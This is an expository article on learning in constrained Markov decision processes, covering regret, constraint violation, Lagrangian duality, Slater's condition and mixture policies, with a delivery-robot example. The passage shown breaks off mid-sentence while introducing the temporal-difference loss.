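# Bounding regret and constraint violation in constrained Markov decision processes with general function approximation

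## What must the agent learn, and how are its mistakes counted?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of decisions. Each action brings a reward and a cost and affects the situation the agent faces next. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a fixed limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, use the model when a single score does not describe good behaviour well. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the example of a battery-powered wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping its queue of packets short. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), mentions the software of a driverless car, which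 must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

An agent that does not know its environment will make mistakes while it learns. Some reduce its reward, and others make it exceed the constraint budget. The goal of online learning theory for CMDPs is to find algorithms that provably keep both the total lost reward and the total constraint violation small.

### The model

Without the budget, the agent's problem is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. Every episode starts in the same state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there.

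A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for acting: for each step and state it assigns a probability to every action. Its value function is the reward that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode,

$$V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

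$$Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}_{r,h+1}(s')\big],\qquad V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a).$$

The agent earns no reward after step $H$, so $V^{\pi}_{r,H+1}=0$. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute all the values by working backwards from the last step.

A CMDP adds a second signal, a cost $c_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a budget $b$ between 0 and $H$. Putting $c$ in place of $r$ in the formulas above gives the cost versions of the value function and the Q-function. Write $V^{\pi}_r$ and $V^{\pi}_c$ for the two values at the start of an episode. The problem is then

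$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\pi}_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_c\le b,$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies open to the agent, and $\pi^*$ denotes a solution. Many papers work instead with a utility $g$ whose expected total must stay above a threshold. Setting $c=1-g$ turns a threshold of $b$ on utility into a budget of $H-b$ on cost, so the two forms describe the same problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives on time and incurs a cost of 1 if it nearly collides with a pedestrian. The fast route crosses a busy square, and the robot is always on time but has a near-collision on 50% of trips. The slow route goes around the square, and the robot is on time on 60% of trips and has a near-collision on 10%. The operator accepts an average of at most 0.3 near-collisions per trip. Always taking the fast route would exceed this limit,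 while always taking the slow route would stay below it. The best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which gives an expected reward of 0.8 and an expected cost of 0.3.

The coin can be needed in other constrained MDPs too. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, and it can be found by choosing the best action in each state, last step first. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that both facts can fail once there is a constraint. Whether an action that uses some of the constraint's budget is worth taking in one state depends on how much the policy uses in other states, including states the agent may not visit on this run. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example. An agent that starts on the right satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and an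 agent that starts on the left can use up that room by making a profitable move that looks forbidden. If the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta>1/2$, the best policy declines the move with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is two thirds when $\beta=3/4$. The best policy therefore depends on the probability of each starting state, and no single policy is best from every start.

### One trajectory per episode

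In the online problem, the agent plays $K$ episodes without knowing the transition probabilities. Before episode $k$, it uses its observations from earlier episodes to pick a policy $\pi^k$. It follows that policy to the end of the episode and sees the states, rewards and costs along its path, but learns nothing directly about the results of other actions. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, call this bandit feedback. The agent also cannot query any state it likes, as it could with a simulator. Papers differ on whether the agent knows the reward and cost functions from the start. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, assume that it does and remark that their results extend easily to the case where it does not.

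Under this protocol, the robot learns nothing about the square from trips along the slow route. It also learns little from a single quiet trip across the square, since half of all such trips are quiet. It has to take the fast route repeatedly to find out how dangerous that route is, and it is exposed to the danger while it learns. Ding and colleagues conclude that an agent that starts with no knowledge of the constraint cannot be expected to satisfy it in every episode, because information about cost arrives only after the agent has committed to a policy. They therefore permit overruns and try to keep their total small. Other work avoids this difficulty by giving the agent a safe policy at the start, which is a substantial assumption.

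### Regret and two kinds of violation

Regret compares the agent's policies with the best policy that respects the budget:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^*}_r-V^{\pi^k}_r\big).$$

For overspending there are two measures in use. With $[x]_+$ standing for $\max\{x,0\}$, they are

$$\mathrm{Violation}_{\text{weak}}(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^k}_c-b\big)\Big]_+,\qquad \mathrm{Violation}_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{\pi^k}_c-b\big]_+.$$

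The weak measure sums the signed violations across episodes and then replaces a negative total with zero, so episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset episodes that violate it. The strong measure replaces each negative term with zero before summing. Strong violation is therefore never smaller than weak violation, and a bound on it is the better guarantee. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" and applies the distinction to regret as well. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "soft" and "hard" instead.

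Here is what the three sums come to for the robot over 1,000 trips.

| Behaviour | Regret | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route every time | −200 | 200 | 200 |
| Slow route every time | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast and slow on alternate trips | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A fair coin before each trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row contains a negative regret, which cannot occur in an ordinary MDP because the benchmark there is the best of all policies. In a CMDP the benchmark is the best policy *within the budget*, and a policy that ignores the budget may well collect more reward. The robot gains 0.2 in reward on each trip by exceeding the cost budget by 0.2. Low regret alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned well. Singh and colleagues prove that an agent can lower its reward regret at will if its costs are unrestricted. They also show that UCRL2, a standard algorithm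 for problems without constraints, settles on a policy that breaks the budget in a small environment where the same state produces both reward and cost. Any useful theorem has to bound both regret and violation for the same run of the same algorithm.

The last two rows differ, even though the robot crosses the square on about half its trips in both, because all three sums use expected values. Before the coin lands, the expected cost of the trip is 0.3, so the policy is within budget whatever happens afterwards. The sums measure the policies the agent chose and don't count the near-collisions that occurred.

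An agent that never improves makes much the same mistake in every episode, so its total grows in proportion to $K$. If the agent learns, the total grows more slowly and the average mistake shrinks towards zero. The usual target is growth like $\sqrt{K}$, because an estimate from $k$ observations typically has an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and these errors add up to about $2\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. If the total is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, the average is at most $C/\sqrt{K}$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ once $K$ exceeds $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. Under this bound, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes.

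In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for ordinary MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The bound also applies to CMDPs, because an ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose budget is too large to constrain the agent.

### When a table of values is too large

The simplest learning algorithms keep a table with one entry for each state, action and step. The lower bound just mentioned grows with the number of states, which limits this approach. Regret can never exceed $HK$, the most reward that $K$ episodes can offer. Even an algorithm whose regret matched $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ exactly would improve on this trivial bound only when $K$ exceeds $SAH$, which means more than one episode per table entry.

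This is no obstacle for a robot that distinguishes twenty places. But if a robot's state includes a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, the image alone can take $2^{10{,}000}$ values, and the robot will hardly ever see the same state twice. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, conclude from the tabular bound that learning in enormous state spaces is hard in the information-theoretic sense unless the problem has some further structure. The agent lacks data, so more computing power does not help.

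Function approximation supplies the structure by replacing the table with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions, chosen before learning starts. The class has one part $\mathcal{F}_h$ for each step, and each member of $\mathcal{F}_h$ maps every state-action pair to a number between 0 and $H$. In a linear class, each pair has $d$ known features, and a candidate is a weighted sum of them. The agent then has $d$ weights to estimate at each step, however many states there are. Another example of a class is the set of all functions that a given neural network can represent. Function approximation is called "general" when the theory limits the complexity of $\mathcal{F}$ but not its form.

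The agent gains the ability to generalise. An observation in one state rules out some of the candidate functions, which narrows the possible values in other states, including ones the agent has never visited. In the bounds, the size of $\mathcal{F}$ partly replaces $S$. The size of a finite class is the number of functions in it. For an infinite class, Jin and colleagues use the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal{F}$ lies within a given small distance of one of them.

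This only helps if the class contains the true Q-functions. *Realizability* is the assumption that $Q^{\pi}_r$ and $Q^{\pi}_c$ belong to $\mathcal{F}$ for every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Jin and colleagues, who study problems without constraints, assume only that their class contains the Q-function of the optimal policy. A constrained learner that judges each policy by both its reward and its cost needs the stronger version. This condition is demanding. If near-collisions in the square depend on the time of day and none of the robot's features reflects the time, no function in the class matches the true cost, and further trips will not remove the error. Realizability is also not enough by itself, since Jin and colleagues point to hardness results for learning with function approximation and add further conditions.

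### From known to unknown dynamics

The theory of CMDPs predates the learning problem. Eitan Altman's 1999 book, the standard reference, covers the case where the transition probabilities are known. The main technique is to describe a policy by the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these probabilities, so a linear programme finds the best policy within the budget.

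Singh and colleagues describe an early method for unknown dynamics, in which the agent estimated the transition probabilities, acted as if the estimates were exact, and was occasionally forced to explore. The method's guarantee held only in the limit of infinite time and did not bound the mistakes made along the way.

Such bounds appeared within a few months of each other in 2020. In January, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumed known transitions but unknown rewards and costs. In February, Singh and colleagues handled unknown transitions. Their agent acts in one unbroken run instead of episodes, and their bounds grow as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

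In March 2020, Efroni and colleagues analysed the tabular episodic problem and obtained growth like $\sqrt{K}$ for both regret and violation. They bounded the strong violation for two algorithms that solve a linear programme in each episode, but only the weak violation for two that apply an adjustable penalty to cost, which are closer to the methods practitioners use. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, from the same month, reached square-root growth even when the losses vary arbitrarily over time.

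Ding and colleagues, also in March, were the first to go beyond the tabular case. They assumed that transitions, rewards and costs are all linear in known features, and proved bounds that depend on the number of features $d$ rather than the number of states, which may be infinite. Their algorithm estimates values by least squares and uses a formula that relies on linearity to compute how uncertain each estimate is. They noted that finding provably efficient algorithms for CMDPs beyond this linear kind remained an open problem. With a general class $\mathcal{F}$ there is no such formula, so the agent needs another way to measure its uncertainty about reward and about cost. The question is whether regret and violation can still both grow only like $\sqrt{K}$.

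## Why can a constraint be replaced by a price on cost?

Under a budget, how much cost is acceptable at one step depends on the cost at the other steps, so working backwards from the last step no longer finds the best policy. Putting a price on cost removes this dependence. If each unit of cost takes away $\lambda$ units of reward, the delivery robot can judge every action by the single score $r_h(s,a)-\lambda c_h(s,a)$, and all the methods for ordinary MDPs apply again. We still have to show that some price leads to the same optimum as the budget.

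### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

For a policy $\pi$ and a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^{\pi}_r-\lambda\,(V^{\pi}_c-b).$$

A policy pays $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the budget and receives $\lambda$ for each unit it leaves unspent. The term $\lambda b$ is the same for all policies, so at a fixed price the best policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. Write

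$$d(\lambda)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi,\lambda)$$

for the value of that solution. The dual problem is to find the price that makes $d(\lambda)$ as small as possible.

For the robot, the fast route has a Lagrangian of $1-0.2\lambda$ and the slow route $0.6+0.2\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, near-collisions carry no penalty and the fast route has the higher value, 1. At $\lambda=2$, the slow route has the higher value, also 1, because the Lagrangian adds 0.4 for the unused budget. The smallest value of $d$ is 0.8, at $\lambda=1$, where the two routes tie. This equals the reward the robot earned by tossing a coin to choose its route while staying within the budget.

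Half of this agreement holds in every problem. Take any policy $\pi$ that respects the budget and any price $\lambda\ge0$. Then

$$V^{\pi}_r\;\le\;V^{\pi}_r-\lambda\,(V^{\pi}_c-b)\;\le\;d(\lambda).$$

The left inequality holds because $V^\pi_c-b$ is not positive, and the right one holds because $d(\lambda)$ is a maximum over policies. This result, called weak duality, holds without any assumption about the environment or $\Pi$. It makes every $d(\lambda)$ an upper bound on the constrained optimum $V^{\pi^*}_r$. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the amount by which that bound exceeds the optimum.

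As a function of the price, $d$ is the maximum of a family of straight lines, one for each policy, so it is convex. Anyone who can solve ordinary MDPs can therefore find the best price easily, however complicated the policies are. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that practitioners had relied on this for years without knowing how far the resulting policies might fall short of the optimum, which depends on the duality gap.

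### From policies to visit counts

The textbook theorems on zero duality gaps require a Lagrangian that is concave in the variable being maximised, but in a CMDP it is not concave in the policy. Suppose an agent goes left or right at each of two steps, and earns 1 if it goes left both times and 0 otherwise. Always going left earns 1 and always going right earns 0. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that goes left with probability 1/2 at each step, so its expected reward is 1/4. If expected reward were concave in the policy, it would be at least 1/2, the average of the two policies' rewards.

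The cure is the technique from Altman's book, which describes a policy by where it takes the agent. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is the table of expected visit counts

$$q^{\pi}_h(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_h=s,\;a_h=a).$$

Since an expected total is a sum of expected parts, both values are linear in this table:

$$V^{\pi}_r=\sum_{h,s,a}q^{\pi}_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a),\qquad V^{\pi}_c=\sum_{h,s,a}q^{\pi}_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a).$$

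Not every table of numbers comes from a policy. Efroni and colleagues list the conditions for the episodic case. The entries cannot be negative, all the probability at step 1 must sit in the starting state, and at each later step the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

Any table that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')$. In states the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action. All the conditions are linear, so every weighted average of two tables that satisfy them also satisfies them. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ of occupancy measures is therefore convex.

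In the left-right example, suppose the state at step 2 records the first move. Under the average of the two occupancy measures, the agent is in the "went left" state half the time, and from there it always goes left again. The division formula then gives a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its first move and repeats that move at the second step. This policy earns 1/2, as linearity requires.

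In these variables, the constrained problem is a linear programme:

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b.$$

The linear programme has one variable for each step, state and action. If a robot's state includes a camera image, the programme is too large for any computer to write down, but a proof of strong duality needs only its linear structure.

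### Why the best price loses nothing

We can plot each policy as a point in the plane, with its overrun $u=V^\pi_c-b$ on the horizontal axis and its reward $v=V^\pi_r$ on the vertical axis. Because both coordinates are linear in $q$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ is convex, the plotted points form a convex set. We then add every point that is worse than some policy's point, with a larger overrun, a smaller reward, or both. The enlarged set $G$ is still convex.

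The constrained optimum is the highest point of $G$ on the vertical axis, at $(0,V^{\pi^*}_r)$. No point directly above it can belong to $G$, since that would require a policy within the budget that earns more than $\pi^*$. Two convex sets that do not meet always have a straight line between them. Here this means that there are numbers $\mu$ and $\nu$, not both zero, with

$$\nu v-\mu u\;\le\;\nu V^{\pi^*}_r\qquad\text{for every }(u,v)\in G.$$

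Neither number can be negative, because $G$ contains points with arbitrarily large overruns and points with arbitrarily low rewards, and either would break the inequality. If $\nu$ is positive, set $\lambda^*=\mu/\nu$ and divide. For every policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_r-\lambda^*(V^{\pi}_c-b)\;\le\;V^{\pi^*}_r.$$

The largest possible left-hand side is $d(\lambda^*)$, so $d(\lambda^*)\le V^{\pi^*}_r$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, and the two together give strong duality:

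$$V^{\pi^*}_r=\min_{\lambda\ge0}d(\lambda)=d(\lambda^*).$$

The optimal price is the slope of the separating line.

The argument fails only if $\nu=0$, because the line is then vertical and has no finite slope. In that case the inequality reduces to $u\ge0$, so every policy has cost at least $b$. Slater's condition rules this out by assuming that some policy $\bar\pi$ stays under the budget by a margin $\xi>0$, so that $V^{\bar\pi}_c\le b-\xi$. A policy that incurs no cost, such as keeping the delivery robot in its depot, satisfies the condition whenever the budget is positive.

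Paternain and colleagues prove the result for continuous states and actions and an infinite horizon in which later rewards count for less. They show that the best reward is a concave function of the requirements, or equivalently that the upper edge of $G$ bends downwards. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition, and they place no restriction on the policies.

### What Slater's condition adds

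With finitely many states and actions, strong duality does not need Slater's condition. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ then has flat faces and finitely many corners, so $G$ has straight edges. Even if the lowest-cost policy uses the whole budget, we can tilt the vertical line slightly and still keep $G$ on one side of it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an agent that acts forever and maximizes its long-run average reward. If some policy satisfies the constraint, an optimal price exists and there is no duality gap.

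Their case is harder than the episodic one because the set of occupancy measures may not be convex. The set contains the interior and all the corners of a convex polytope, and lacks only some points on the boundary. A linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner, so the missing points do not change the dual value. Points in the interior come arbitrarily close to any missing boundary point, so the best constrained reward does not change either. Convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a zero duality gap.

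In larger spaces an optimal price may not exist without the margin. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, picking a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and earns $\sqrt{x}$ at a cost of $x$, with a budget of zero. The only choice within the budget is $x=0$, which earns nothing. At a price $\lambda\ge1/2$ the agent picks $x=1/(4\lambda^2)$, and the dual value is $1/(4\lambda)$. This tends to zero as the price grows, so there is no duality gap. But no finite price attains the limit, because the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero.

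The margin also limits the size of the price, and the proof takes one line. Since $d(\lambda^*)$ is at least the Lagrangian of the Slater policy,

$$V^{\pi^*}_r=d(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;V^{\bar\pi}_r-\lambda^*(V^{\bar\pi}_c-b)\;\ge\;V^{\bar\pi}_r+\lambda^*\xi,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{V^{\pi^*}_r-V^{\bar\pi}_r}{\xi}\;\le\;\frac{H}{\xi}.$$

The last step uses only the fact that rewards over an episode total between 0 and $H$. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) states the bound $H/\xi$, and Zhou and colleagues also give the sharper middle expression, which is smaller when the Slater policy has a wider margin or a higher reward. For the robot, the slow route is a Slater policy with a reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2, so the middle expression is $(0.8-0.6)/0.2=1$, which equals the optimal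 price. Staying in the depot has a larger margin of 0.3 but earns no reward, so it gives a weaker bound of about 2.7.

Ding and colleagues prove the slightly more general result that any price $\lambda$ with $d(\lambda)\le C$ is at most $(C-V^{\bar\pi}_r)/\xi$, so prices that nearly solve the dual problem also lie in a bounded range.

A learning algorithm needs such a range because it adjusts the price as it learns, and the price multiplies any error in the estimated cost. An error of 0.01 shifts the Lagrangian by 0.01 times the price, so an unlimited price could magnify small errors without limit. The algorithms therefore keep the price between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$ set somewhat above the bound on $\lambda^*$. For instance, *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a cap of at least four times the largest possible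 return divided by the margin. Setting a cap this way requires knowing a lower bound on the margin $\xi$. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the margin but not the policy that attains it. If the margin is one hundredth of $H$, the general bound on the price is 100, and setting the cap cautiously high makes the later guarantees correspondingly weaker.

The optimal price is also an exchange rate. The separating-line inequality rearranges to

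$$V^{\pi}_r\;\le\;V^{\pi^*}_r+\lambda^*(V^{\pi}_c-b),$$

so a policy can gain at most $\lambda^*$ units of reward for each unit by which it exceeds the budget. The robot that always took the fast route gained 200 over 1,000 trips and overspent by 200, which is the full rate of 1. Summed over episodes, the inequality stops regret from falling far below zero unless violation is large, a fact that *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses to extract a bound on violation. The sum makes sense only if every episode has the same optimum, and *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains why the method breaks down when rewards change between episodes.

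### The right price does not identify the right policy

Strong duality is a statement about values, so an agent that knows $\lambda^*$ and maximises the Lagrangian will obtain the right Lagrangian value but may still pick the wrong policy. At a price of 1, the robot's fast route, its slow route and every mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian value, so always taking the fast route maximises the Lagrangian even though it exceeds the budget.

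Such ties are common, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains. At any fixed price the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic solution, but the constrained problem often has only randomised solutions. Each of these maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so it must tie with the deterministic policy that solves the MDP at that price.

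Their example is an agent that monitors two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each and wants to spend the rest at its base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. The optimal policy chooses between the available moves with a fair coin and spends a third of the time at each of the three places. Each site has its own price for falling short. If both prices are below 1, the best response is to be at the base as often as possible, which is half the time. If one price is above 1 and higher than the other, the best response is to stay at that price's site forever. If both prices equal 1, all policies tie. No fixed weighting of the three goals therefore singles out the optimal policy.

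The agent can still reach the optimum by averaging over time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues raise the price of a site after the agent has visited it less than required and lower the price after the agent has visited it more than required. In their simulation, the agent keeps switching between never staying at a site and always staying there. Neither policy solves the problem alone, but on average the agent spends the required third of its time at the site. Drawing one of the past policies at random gives the same average behaviour. They prove that, in general, the procedure's long-run averages satisfy the constraints and its average reward comes within a small distance of the optimum, set by how fast the price moves.

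### Restricted policy classes

So far $\Pi$ has contained every policy, which made $\mathcal{Q}$ convex. An agent in a very large environment has to use a smaller class, such as the policies that a neural network of a given size can represent, or those that always take the best action according to some function in $\mathcal{F}$. The occupancy measures of such a class may not form a convex set.

The smallest example has one step and two policies. Policy A has reward 1 and cost 1, and policy B has reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is 0.5, so only B satisfies it, and the best single policy earns 0. The Lagrangians are $1-0.5\lambda$ for A and $0.5\lambda$ for B.

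| Price $\lambda$ | Lagrangian of A | Lagrangian of B | Dual value $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest dual value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Slater's condition holds, since B meets the budget with a margin of 0.5. The gap comes from the shape of the class. In the plane of overruns and rewards, A and B are isolated points, and the line through them crosses the vertical axis at a height of 0.5, where the class has no policy.

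A mixture policy attains the dual value. If the agent tosses a fair coin before the episode to choose between A and B, its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5, which respects the budget. The loss from not mixing can be even larger. With a budget of 0.99, B is still the only single policy allowed and earns 0, while a mixture that chooses A with probability 0.99 earns 0.99 in expectation. Ding and Lavaei cite Altman's general result that the best deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

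The same repair works for any class. Let $p$ be a probability distribution over $\Pi$, and let the agent draw a policy from $p$ at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. For a finite class, its values are

$$V^{p}_r=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}p(\pi)\,V^{\pi}_r,\qquad V^{p}_c=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}p(\pi)\,V^{\pi}_c.$$

The expected reward and cost of a mixture are linear in $p$, and the distributions over $\Pi$ form a convex set, whatever form the policies take. The constrained problem is again a linear programme, now with one variable per policy, and strong duality follows as before. Mixing does not change $d(\lambda)$, because an average of Lagrangians cannot exceed the largest of them, but it raises the constrained optimum to the dual value. The duality gap of a finite class is therefore exactly the reward the agent gives up by committing to a single policy. With one constraint, some optimal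 mixture uses at most two policies.

The agent has to draw one of the policies at the start of each episode. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not reproduce their mixture, as the left-right example showed, and neither does averaging the weights of two neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues see no general way to represent an average of parameterised policies except to store all of them, which they consider impractical. When $\Pi$ contains every policy, the division formula gives a single policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture, but a restricted class may not contain that policy.

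A duality gap can also arise in teams of agents, so small classes are not its only cause. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that share a goal but choose their actions independently. Each agent can randomise, but the agents have no shared source of randomness. Two robots that meet in a corridor can each go left or right at random, but they cannot agree to both go left half the time and both go right the other half. Independence imposes a quadratic condition on the occupancy measures, which makes the set of achievable measures nonconvex. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with a gap of 3/4 and prove that a gap appears exactly when every optimal joint policy requires coordinated randomness.

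### How small is the gap for a rich class?

*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states that a parameterised policy class has no duality gap if Slater's condition holds and the occupancy measures of the class, together with their limit points, form a convex set. Few designers could check this for a neural network. Paternain and colleagues give an approximate result under a more tangible condition. Suppose that for every policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by a total of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Then the dual value of the class is below the optimum over all policies by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, where the constant grows with the horizon and the optimal price.

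The reason is easy to follow in the episodic setting. A difference of $\varepsilon$ at each step can change an expected total by at most $\delta=\varepsilon H^2/2$, because early deviations also affect which states the agent visits later. Tighten the budget to $b-\delta$, take the best of all policies for the tighter budget, and let $\lambda_\delta$ be its optimal price. Tightening lowers the optimum by at most $\lambda_\delta\,\delta$. The closest policy in the class may cost $\delta$ more and earn $\delta$ less, so it still respects the original budget, and its reward is at least

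$$V^{\pi^*}_r-(1+\lambda_\delta)\,\delta,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best of all policies. A rich class therefore has a nearly optimal single policy and a small gap. The argument needs $\delta$ to be smaller than the Slater margin, since otherwise the tighter budget may leave no policy at all.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. They coarsened the policy class by forcing the agent to act the same way in neighbouring cells. The duality gap grew as they merged more cells, and with the coarsest classes the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also concede that many policy classes used in practice do not meet their condition. For example, a network often outputs only the mean, or the mean and spread, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent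 an even chance of swerving left or right, which is the kind of randomness that a constraint may require.

The condition also fails for the class that contains only A and B. A fair coin differs from either policy by a total of 1, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the bound is useless. Mixing removes the entire gap in this class without any assumption about how well its members approximate other policies. This makes mixing more useful for general function approximation, because the theory can leave the form of $\Pi$ open.

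Mixing cannot add behaviour that the class lacks. If a third policy outside $\Pi$ earned 1 with zero cost, no mixture of A and B would come near it. When a learner works with distributions over $\Pi$, $\pi^*$ in the definition of regret is the best mixture of policies in $\Pi$. This benchmark is at least as demanding as the best single policy in the class, and in the two-policy example it is higher by half the available reward.

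## How can the agent score policies it has not tried?

To compare the policies in $\Pi$ for a given Lagrange multiplier, the agent needs each policy's Lagrangian, which depends on its expected reward and expected cost. Running every policy many times and averaging the results would take too long. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 trips for each, the delivery robot would make a million trips, most of them with poor policies, before it could choose.

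The agent can score a policy it has not tried by reusing its records of past episodes. Each step is recorded as a state, an action, a reward, a cost and a next state. The probability of the next state depends on the state and the action but not on the policy that chose the action, so one record is evidence about every policy that might take the same action in that state. Suppose the fast route brings the robot to the edge of the square, where it sees whether the square is busy and can either cross or turn back. If its policy was to always cross on some past trips and to always turn back on others, its records are enough to evaluate a policy it has never followed, which is to cross only when the square is empty.

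*Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) turns this idea into a method for a general class $\mathcal{F}$. The paper develops the method for games against an opponent and then adapts it to CMDPs. The method assumes that $\Pi$ is finite, and it gives every policy in $\Pi$ a new score in each episode.

### The squared loss and its bias

For a candidate function $f$, write $f_h(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)f_h(s,a)$ for the value it assigns to a state when the agent follows $\pi$. The one-step backup of $f_{h+1}$ under $\pi$ is

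$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1})(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big].$$

The Bellman residual is the difference $f_h-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}$. Only the true Q-function of $\pi$ has a residual of zero at every step, state and action, so the residual is a natural test of a candidate. The backup for costs, $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{c,h}$, replaces $r_h$ with $c_h$.

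The agent cannot compute the backup, because it does not know the transition probabilities. It can replace the expectation with the next state it actually saw. Before episode $k$, this gives the squared temporal-difference loss

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(g,f_{h+1})=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\Big(g(s^i_h,a^i_h)-r^i_h-f_{h+1}(s^i_{h+1},\pi)\Big)^2.$$

The obvious plan is to look for a candidate with a small loss $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(f_h,f_{h+1})$ at every step. This plan fails when transitions are random. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so for a fixed state and action the expected loss is

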